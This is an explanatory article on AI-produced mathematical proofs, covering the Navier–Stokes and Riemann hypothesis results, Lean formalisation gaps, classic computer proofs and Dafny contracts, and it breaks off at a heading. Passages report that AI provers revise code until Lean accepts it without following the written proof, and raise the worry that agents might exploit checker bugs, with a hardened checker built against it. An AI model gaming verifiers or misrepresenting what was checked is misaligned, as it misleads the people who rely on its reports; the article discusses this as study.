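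*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a paper with the same title as the lecture, considers what happens if an AI tool produces a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. AI-written papers often fail to relate a result to earlier work, or to give the overview readers need to decide whether the argument is worth reading. The paper predicts that AI tools will become considerably better at exposition, although it is a less clearly defined goal than verification.

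Tao's post on unit distances is a worked example of digestion. He wanted to put the known constructions on a common footing, using as little number theory as possible. One of them was new. Someone using Anthropic's Mythos model had found a weaker version of OpenAI's result that needs less number theory. Tao shows that the constructions differ mainly in two quantities:

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the number system | Pairs at distance 1 |
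|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | grows | fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | grows | grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI | fixed | grows | n^(1 + c) |

In each row, c is some positive constant. Tao can easily imagine someone finding the Mythos construction first, as a natural modification of Erdős's, and reaching OpenAI's from there. A reader who checked every line of the AI's proof could miss this connection. Tao used AI tools for initial summaries of the arguments and for help with the basics of algebraic number theory.

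People who understand a method can also use it elsewhere and see where it will fail. Bloom, Sawin and two others soon used the idea of raising the degree to disprove another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Sawin also explained why the method faces serious obstacles in the related problem of how many different distances a set of points must have. Each prime helps much less there than with unit distances.

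Even a very short solution can take work to understand. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that anyone can verify with a brief calculation. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian, the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives, is a nonzero constant. A general map of degree seven in three variables has 360 coefficients to choose, but 1,329 coefficients of its Jacobian must be zero for the Jacobian to be constant. The calculation confirms that they are all zero for the counterexample, but it doesn't explain why, just as multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't show why 8051 has factors. Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simpler polynomials, which explained most of the coincidences, though one still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

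### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that such a flow can. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI's example involves a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti.

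OpenAI had started only a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens, which would cost $6–10 million at the company's public prices. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, also using AI. In August they had proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can break down when an outside force pushes on the fluid. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew about their approach, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

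Mathematicians who tried to read the 166 pages told NPR they had learned little. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans". He said it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas feed into one another, but he thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. He wasn't happy with his own rushed, AI-influenced paper either, but said its introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

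These comments date from 22 September, and a better account might take months. OpenAI had announced an independent group of mathematicians the day before to help it review and explain new results, though the group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

Dividing the Navier–Stokes paper into numbered lemmas was not enough to make it understandable. Gómez-Serrano wanted to know which lemmas mattered and how they fitted together. Alon and colleagues explained this for the unit distance proof by motivating the whole argument around two lemmas. But their task was easier, because the proof was much shorter and OpenAI gave experts time to work on it before the announcement. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference comes from the writing and how much from the mathematics.

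### Did Lean check the argument in the paper?

Few mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes result is wrong, mainly because the Lean version compiles. But the Lean code is separate from the paper and can prove the theorem by a different argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can happen with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The theorem is true, but the factorisation is wrong. At x = 0, the original expression is 1 and the supposed factorisation is −1. A Lean proof that followed the text would have to include this false step:

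```
have step : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
    = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  ring
```

Lean would reject the incorrect factorisation in the written proof. But when the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

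Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. For an equation with a given function F, the lemma bounds the solution and its first m derivatives. In the paper, the bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments break F into waves and add up their contributions to the solution. Solving the equation can multiply the contribution of a wave of frequency k by about k, while each extra derivative of F divides it by about k. With four extra derivatives, each contribution shrinks like 1/k³. The number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k, so their combined contribution shrinks like 1/k², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. The Lean code adds up contributions that shrink like 1/k⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

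The paper's estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. The calculation above suggests that the paper's estimate is also sound, and the mismatch doesn't affect the theorem in Lean, which has its own proof. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the paper and the code derive a bound on pressure by different methods and reach results that are hard to compare. They say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct.

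OpenAI describes the Lean repository as formalising "the results presented in" its papers. This could be true even if the Lean proofs use different arguments from the papers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Lean had checked every lemma in them.

These mismatches are unsurprising when an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, because that process does not reward the system for following the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

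### Why faithful translation has no general guarantee

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists.

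If the equation is x + y = n, then N doesn't exist, because x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n. A Lean translation can hide this problem because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns besides n, whether N exists. This holds even if the algorithm can always find out whether a given program eventually stops. Bastounis and colleagues then make the definition of N more complicated to get a series of even harder problems. They conclude that no AI system can always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists.

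The theorem doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. A system could handle every ordinary textbook and fail only on equations designed to defeat it. It could also report when it has no answer, or leave the existence of N as a visible gap in the Lean code. A careful author would normally prove that N exists, and the system would then only have to translate that proof. The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, where both versions are clear.

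Experience is a better reason for caution. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. The project's paper said that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Jack McCarthy, who examined the formalised statements, said he couldn't find one without a fatal error.

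### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

Faithful translation is possible for simpler texts. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents Pistis, a system that translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. One example is the proposition that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal.

Euclid supposes that the sides are unequal, cuts the longer one down to the length of the shorter, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one. A much quicker Lean proof reflects the triangle onto itself. The two proofs are interchangeable in Lean, but the quick one doesn't show whether Euclid's reasoning works.

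Mao and colleagues therefore set five conditions that a faithful translation has to meet:

1. The segments of the text together make up the whole written proof.
2. Each segment makes exactly one claim.
3. The formal version of each claim, and of its assumptions, means the same as the original.
4. The claims appear in the same order in the formal proof.
5. If a segment cites an earlier proposition, the formal proof has that proposition available before the step that needs it.

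Human experts check conditions 2 and 3, and a script checks the other three. Once a translation meets the first four conditions, the system tries to prove each claim in Lean and checks the citations. If it can't prove a claim, it looks for a counterexample. For the polynomial above, this method would isolate the wrong factorisation as a separate claim, which x = 0 would refute.

Mao and colleagues tested Pistis on 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements*. It exposed at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two places where the English translation cites the wrong proposition. In 127 blind reviews, human readers preferred its proofs 2.89 times as often as those of an earlier project that also claimed to be faithful.

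These conditions don't guarantee perfect faithfulness, which Mao and colleagues argue no translation can achieve because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the text leaves open. Euclid's proofs are also short and use familiar ideas, and the system started from existing formal statements. To use the same method on the Navier–Stokes paper, experts would have to compare every sentence of its 166 pages with the formal version. They would then know whether Lean had checked the written argument, but might still not know which parts mattered.

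### What is an unread proof worth?

Some mathematicians think that a proof loses most of its value if nobody understands it. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota" of theorems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal called problem-solving a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and warned that mass-producing verdicts of "true" or "false" could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Collas (2026) describes shared understanding as the real product and the written proof as a residue. On this view, AI makes written proofs very easy to produce but doesn't supply the shared understanding.

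But a verdict can be useful by itself. Anyone can use a theorem that Lean has checked as a lemma without reading its proof, if they understand what the theorem states. If Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, every theorem proved by assuming the hypothesis would hold without that assumption. Bastounis and colleagues agree that such a verdict would be useful, but point out that mathematicians also hope a proof would provide techniques they could use elsewhere.

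A verdict can also show people where to look. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine authors, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, he thinks the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint would help a lot, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof, but that they had no particular reason to try without the AI's claim. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to find one, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

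How much value is lost therefore depends on what people wanted from the result. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day. Buckmaster hopes that deeper insight into the equations will provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence. Knowing only that a flow can break down doesn't provide those tools.

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) is more optimistic about handing verification to machines. It notes that mathematicians have adapted to new technology before, and predicts that they will restructure proofs so that software does the tedious calculations that authors once laid out for people to check. People would then have less to read. But *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) warns that libraries maintained by AI agents will grow faster than anyone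 can read them. It raises the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read, and predicts that papers and summaries for human readers will matter more than verification.

Those papers and summaries also have to be correct. Bastounis and colleagues think the worst outcome would be mathematicians accepting a wrong explanation of an important theorem because a different proof had passed in Lean. People could still safely use the theorem, but anyone who tried to reuse the published argument would be relying on a mistake.

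## What if the pieces are too large or too many?

Dividing a proof into lemmas doesn't always bring it within a reader's reach. She can run into three different limits:

- One piece may be too large to hold in mind, because its proof is a single huge calculation.
- The pieces may all be easy, but there may be a million of them.
- The statement itself may be long. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, rests on about 5,600 lines of new definitions.

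A computer can check a huge calculation or a million small cases, but a person still has to read a long statement.

### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible, which means that four colours are enough for every map with fewer regions.

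A smallest map that needs more than four colours can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that region with one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the region. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which would leave one free. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument of this kind shows that it can't occur in such a map.

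The proof also needs a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. Each region gets a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If exactly three regions meet at every corner, the scores on a complete map add up to 12. On a cube, for instance, each of the six faces has four neighbours and so scores 2. Since the total is positive, some region must have five neighbours or fewer.

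In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had shown that every region on this short list was reducible. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with larger arrangements, 1,936 in total according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025). To show that every map contains one of them, Appel and Haken moved scores between neighbouring regions by fixed rules. The scores always add up to 12, so some region ends up with a positive score, and one of the listed arrangements must lie near it.

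Even one of these arrangements can be too much for a reader to check. Some have a ring of 14 regions around them, and there are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, not counting those that differ only in the names of the colours. Appel and Haken's computer had to account for all of them, and it took more than a thousand hours to work through the whole list of arrangements.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check this proof but gave up. They reported that even the part meant to be checked by hand was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. In 1997 they published their own proof, which follows the same plan with 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in 2005 with Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. He proved in Coq that the program that checks the arrangements is correct, so he didn't have to trust it.

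### Does somebody have to survey the proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four colour theorem meant changing the idea of proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check all of it. One lemma in Appel and Haken's proof, that all the arrangements are reducible, rested on a computer run that nobody could survey. Trust in that lemma was therefore partly empirical, like trust in an experimental result.

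Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a colleague called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Simon may always be right, but nobody can check those steps. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, even if we have better reasons to trust computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers change how people check proofs but not the idea of proof. Gonthier's work partly supports Teller, because it gives every step of the argument in a form that anyone can check with other software. Tymoczko was still right that readers' confidence depends partly on machines working properly. Readers now rely on a general proof checker that many people have tested, whereas in 1976 they relied on a program written for one theorem.

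### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal balls can fill at most about 74% of space, was even harder to referee. Hales announced it in 1998, after his student Samuel Ferguson had proved one of the hardest cases. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The text reduces the infinitely many possible packings to several thousand graphs that show which balls lie close together. The programs then rule out each graph that might represent a denser packing.

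The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy, and the journal published the paper in 2005 without full certification.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the proof, which he and more than twenty others completed in 2014. According to Yu and Jia, the few hundred pages became about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A person reading 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to finish.

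People also had to check the connections between parts of the formal proof. The team checked the list of graphs in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and most of the rest in another, HOL Light. The main theorem in HOL Light has the form "if the list of graphs is complete and certain inequalities hold, then the Kepler conjecture is true". Someone had to confirm that the list in that assumption was the one checked in Isabelle.

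### A 200-terabyte proof

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

The possible half is easy to check, because a program can test a suitable colouring of the first 7,824 numbers against the roughly 9,500 triples in less than a second. The impossible half requires excluding 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues split the problem by choosing a number and treating "red" and "blue" as separate cases, then splitting each case again. A computer derived a contradiction in each of the resulting cases, of which there were about a million.

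The record of these derivations takes up about 200 terabytes, or around 100 billion printed pages at 2,000 characters a page. Yu and Jia report that replaying and checking it takes about two days on a modern computing cluster. Each step is simple enough for a patient person to follow, but they wouldn't learn much from doing so.

In all three proofs, a person can leave the individual cases to a machine but has to check three other things:

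| Proof | Reduction to cases | Why the cases cover everything | What checks the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | A smallest counterexample contains no reducible arrangement | Scores that add up to 12 force one of the 633 arrangements to appear | A program proved correct in Coq |
| Kepler | A denser packing would produce one of the listed graphs | A complete enumeration of the graphs, checked in Isabelle | HOL Light |
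| Pythagorean triples | Each triple gives two conditions, "not all red" and "not all blue" | Every split includes both colours | A small program that replays the recorded steps |

A gap in the third column is especially dangerous because checking the listed cases can't reveal a missing one. Formalisation helps here. Gonthier proved in Coq that every map contains one of the arrangements, so readers of his version don't have to check this themselves.

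### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes follows a standard estimate. Below ten billion, for example, there are about 455 million primes, and the estimate is wrong by only about 3,100. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that every zero is a complex number with real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If so, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

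On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalisation to related functions. He released a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, produced with Claude after about six weeks of work, but did not publish a written proof.

Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge chose the approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" towards the end. Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

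The library could still be checked quickly because its main theorem has a short statement that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on that statement well over a year before the proof existed. It reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
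```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires a function to return a value for every input.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Their post, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons:

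1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two comparison tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof.

This post had already reported confirming the statement when Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks. He writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they covered all 175,187 files and found no axioms beyond Lean's usual three.

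With so much code, a fault in a checker could easily go unnoticed. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, to guard against it. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The Lean community used it on Alpöge's library.

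Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

### How long would it take to read?

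A mathematician who reads 100 lines of Lean an hour would need 170,000 hours to read Alpöge's library, or 85 years at 2,000 working hours a year. One independent checker, nanoda, checked it in about 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

However, much of the library was unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two shorter versions that prove exactly the same theorems:

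| Version | Lines | Reading time at 100 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 85 years |
| Readable | 300,000 | 18 months |
| Compact | 76,000 | 19 weeks |

The rate is an assumption, and a line of the compact version may well take longer to read than a line of the others. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran on the compact version accepted it. The compact version is about as long as Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem, which has around 60,000 lines, but it can use a much larger library.

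Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said this figure was a joke and that the Lean code "is full of garbage" but compiles. So neither the page count nor the 17 million lines is good evidence of how long a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to be.

### What people can read so far

Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, isolates the part of the argument that a specialist can read most easily. Olga Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, builds on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and a guide by Rubinstein. Her six-page note divides the theorem into two claims:

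- A certain weighted sum over prime numbers stays below a given bound on average.
- If it does, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The sum is evaluated only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The value at j⁴ is weighted by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the result still approximates an average over all numbers. As MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains, a zero away from the line would make the average swing upwards far enough to break the bound, so if the bound always holds, no such zero exists.

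A reader can check the second claim by itself, but most of the difficulty is in the first. Holtz states that she doesn't derive the arithmetic estimate the first claim needs, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean proof for that estimate.

Rubinstein's 265-page draft, which he wrote with several AI systems, goes further into the first claim, reducing it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. Together, these properties can rule out almost every possibility. For example, the only whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 is 0.

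Root.cz describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems largely prepared them, and no independent person had fully reviewed either by about 1 December. A team in Zagreb says it used its own AI platform to produce the first readable account of the whole proof, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. So by early December there were several accounts of the argument, but no complete written proof that independent mathematicians had read and accepted.

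People have used the result anyway. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) assumes a statement that follows from the Riemann hypothesis and derives a result about a large class of related functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer, because it considers a solution for its million-dollar prize only after the solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

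### One opaque piece in a fluid proof

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a flow can break down with no outside force, whereas OpenAI's September proof used one. A person could read the 79 pages, but a key step depends on a numerical certificate, a file of numbers that a program has to check.

For example, we can prove that some number has a square of exactly 2 by supplying 1.41 and 1.42 as a certificate. Their squares are 1.9881 and 2.0164, and squares change continuously, so some number between them has a square of 2. The two numbers explain little, but a reader can check them and see why they are enough. If the certificate is a file of thousands of numbers, a program can do the arithmetic, and the reader can still check the lemma giving the conditions they must satisfy.

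Alpöge and Buckmaster did not release their file with the paper. When Hindustan Times reported on the result, no one outside the team could fully check it, by hand or by machine. Splitting the other 79 pages into clearer lemmas would not have helped, because the conclusion depended on a single piece, the missing file.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

When nobody can understand a proof, the theorem may have no short explanation, or mathematicians may not have found the concepts that would make one possible.

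Yu and Jia lean towards the first interpretation for many AI proofs. They argue that long human proofs usually have a hierarchy of lemmas that people can summarise, while AI provers often produce steps with little visible structure. They add that removing steps may break the proof, and they find it plausible that some AI proofs are already close to the shortest possible. Theorems about proof length show that some true statements have only very long proofs in a given system, but we can't tell from them which statements those are, and a long AI proof may just be longer than it needs to be.

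Much of the Riemann proof was waste. Sernau's team removed 99.6% of it without changing the theorems. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The rest may be harder to shorten, because that requires finding a simplifying idea rather than deleting unneeded code. The difficult bound still has no short proof that people can read.

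The four colour theorem gives some support to the first interpretation. Mathematicians reduced 1,936 arrangements to 633, but after fifty years the known proofs still depend on long computations. For the Pythagorean triples, there may be no reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825 except that all the smaller cases happen to work. Even then, a short argument might show that it has to fail somewhere.

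Evidence that concepts are missing is much easier to find than evidence that no short explanation exists. Finding one short proof would settle the question, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. There are also too many possibilities to search them all. If a half-page proof has 1,000 characters and each can be any of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 candidates. Researchers can sometimes prove that a theorem has no short proof in a restricted system, but it may still have one outside that system. For example, the pigeonhole principle has only long proofs in resolution, but adding new definitions makes short proofs possible.

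Researchers could still look for weaker evidence in the Riemann case. If several teams rewrote the proof independently and all arrived at the same long calculation, that calculation would seem hard to avoid. If new concepts kept shortening the calculation, and also shortened proofs of other theorems, its original length would seem to result from missing ideas. The teams would have to count the new definitions and supporting lemmas when measuring the length.

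## How does division into parts make a program checkable?

Programmers routinely rely on code they haven't read. Someone who calls a library's sorting function usually trusts its description without reading its code. Modular verification makes this habit rigorous by giving each function a contract. A proof about one function may use the contracts of the others but not their code.

Contracts use an idea that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A Hoare triple, now written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Here are two triples about whole numbers:

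```
{x ≥ 0}  y := x + 1  {y ≥ 1}
{y ≥ 1}  z := 2 * y  {z ≥ 2}
```

The first triple's postcondition, y ≥ 1, is the second's precondition, so if x ≥ 0 before both lines run, z ≥ 2 afterward. This shared condition works like a lemma.

A function's contract is a triple about its body. Verifying a program that calls the function then takes three steps:

1. Prove once that the body meets the contract.
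2. At each call, prove that the precondition holds for the inputs.
3. After the call, assume the postcondition and nothing else about the result.

The third step lets a programmer rewrite a function such as `prime_factor` without affecting its callers. The contract must also list any outside data the function may change, or callers couldn't assume the rest of their data was unchanged.

Contracts save work as the doubling lemmas did, because a reader checks each function's body once, however often the program calls it.

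### The median of a list

The median of a list with an odd number of entries is the middle entry after sorting, so the median of [7, 1, 5] is 5. Here is a program for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  return [];
}

method Median(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
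  requires |a| % 2 == 1
{
  var b := Sort(a);
  return b[|b| / 2];
}
```

The `ensures` clause is the postcondition of `Sort` and requires the output to be sorted. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two entries in the wrong order, so this useless function meets its contract.

Dafny rejects `Median`, even though the fault is in the contract of `Sort`. The `requires` clause of `Median` guarantees that `a` has at least one entry, but the contract of `Sort` allows `b` to be empty, and an empty list has no middle entry.

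Requiring b to be as long as a would remove this error but leave the contract too weak. For [7, 1, 5], `Sort` could return [0, 0, 0], and the median would come out as 0. Requiring the same values as well is still not enough, because `Sort` could turn [1, 1, 5] into [1, 5, 5]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, in which each value appears as often as before. One more line in the contract says so:

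```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

`Median` needs a postcondition too. If the list has 2k + 1 entries, at least k + 1 of them must be no larger than the result m, and at least k + 1 must be no smaller. Only the median satisfies both conditions. We can now prove that `Median` is correct:

1. Since b is a rearrangement of a, it has 2k + 1 entries. Counting from 0, its middle entry is b[k].
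2. Since b is sorted, the k + 1 entries from b[0] to b[k] are no larger than b[k], and the k + 1 entries from b[k] to b[2k] are no smaller.
3. Since a has the same entries as b, the same counts hold for a.

This proof doesn't depend on how `Sort` works. `Median`'s contract doesn't require sorting, so a programmer could switch to a faster method that finds the middle entry without sorting the whole list, and every caller's proof would still hold.

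### Where to divide a program

In 1972 David Parnas proposed that designers choose a program's modules by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then making each module hide one of those decisions from the others.

Parnas's main example is a program that reads lines of text, forms every rotation of the words in each line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious division follows the order of the work, with modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But these modules all work directly on the stored text, so changing how it is stored could affect all of them. In his alternative, one module stores the lines and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word, so only that module has to change when the storage does.

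Dividing the program by size, say into 100-line files, ignores these decisions, so a reader of one file might still need to know how the others store the text. Code that uses a large module can be easier to check than code that uses a small one if the large module's contract is shorter. Parnas mainly wanted to make programs easy to change, but his criterion also helps a reader, because a contract needn't mention what the module hides.

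### Splitting a program and putting it back together

AI systems can use the same kind of division to find proofs. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) presents Prometheus, a system that verifies Dafny programs. Given code and a specification, Prometheus has to add whatever else Dafny needs to complete the proof.

Loops are the main difficulty. To verify one, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. If a loop adds up a list, for example, the invariant could be that the running total equals the sum of the entries added so far. When one loop is inside another, the inner loop's invariants must also describe what the outer loop has done.

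One of Wang and colleagues' examples finds the largest sum of neighbouring entries in a list, which is 5 for [2, −5, 4, 1]. The outer loop chooses where to start adding, and the inner loop tries each place to stop. Prometheus handles such a program in four stages:

1. An AI model moves the inner loop into a separate method and writes a contract for it.
2. The model adds invariants and other hints to each method. If Dafny can't confirm one, the model proposes a lemma, which it may have to split again.
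3. If the inner method's contract is too weak to prove the outer method correct, the model strengthens it. The weakest possible contract is "ensures true", which any result satisfies.
4. Once Dafny accepts both methods, the model merges them into the original program and adapts the proof.

Wang and colleagues compared Prometheus with the same AI model receiving only Dafny's error messages:

| Tasks | Error messages only | Prometheus |
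|---|---|---|
| 22 programs that work on lists | 15 | 19 |
| 13 programs with rewritten specifications | 4 | 9 |
| 8 harder programs, with proof outlines from people | 2 | 7 |

A task counts as solved if at least one of five runs succeeded. All four extra successes in the first row involved nested loops. The tests are small, and the main model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is far weaker than current ones, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the success rates.

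More separation didn't always help. Of eight programs with nested loops, Prometheus succeeded on seven when the inner method received the whole list, but on only five when it received just the part it needed. Receiving only that part made the inner method more independent, but it was often hard to relate a fact about the part back to the whole list.

Wang and colleagues want AI to prove the lemmas that are obvious to people but tedious to justify to Dafny, and people to outline the proofs that need insight. For example, one specification defines the sum of a list as its first entry plus the sum of the rest, but the code starts at the front of the list and adds each entry to a running total. People can easily see that the two sums agree, but Dafny needs a lemma. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the version of the specification that people find clearest and letting AI prove the connection,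 rather than rewriting the specification to match the code. This helps the reader, who has to read the specification but not the lemma.

Prometheus divides the code to find a proof, however, and then restores the original nested loops in the final program. Anyone who wants to understand the program might prefer the version with two methods and two contracts.

### Choosing lemmas that a machine can prove

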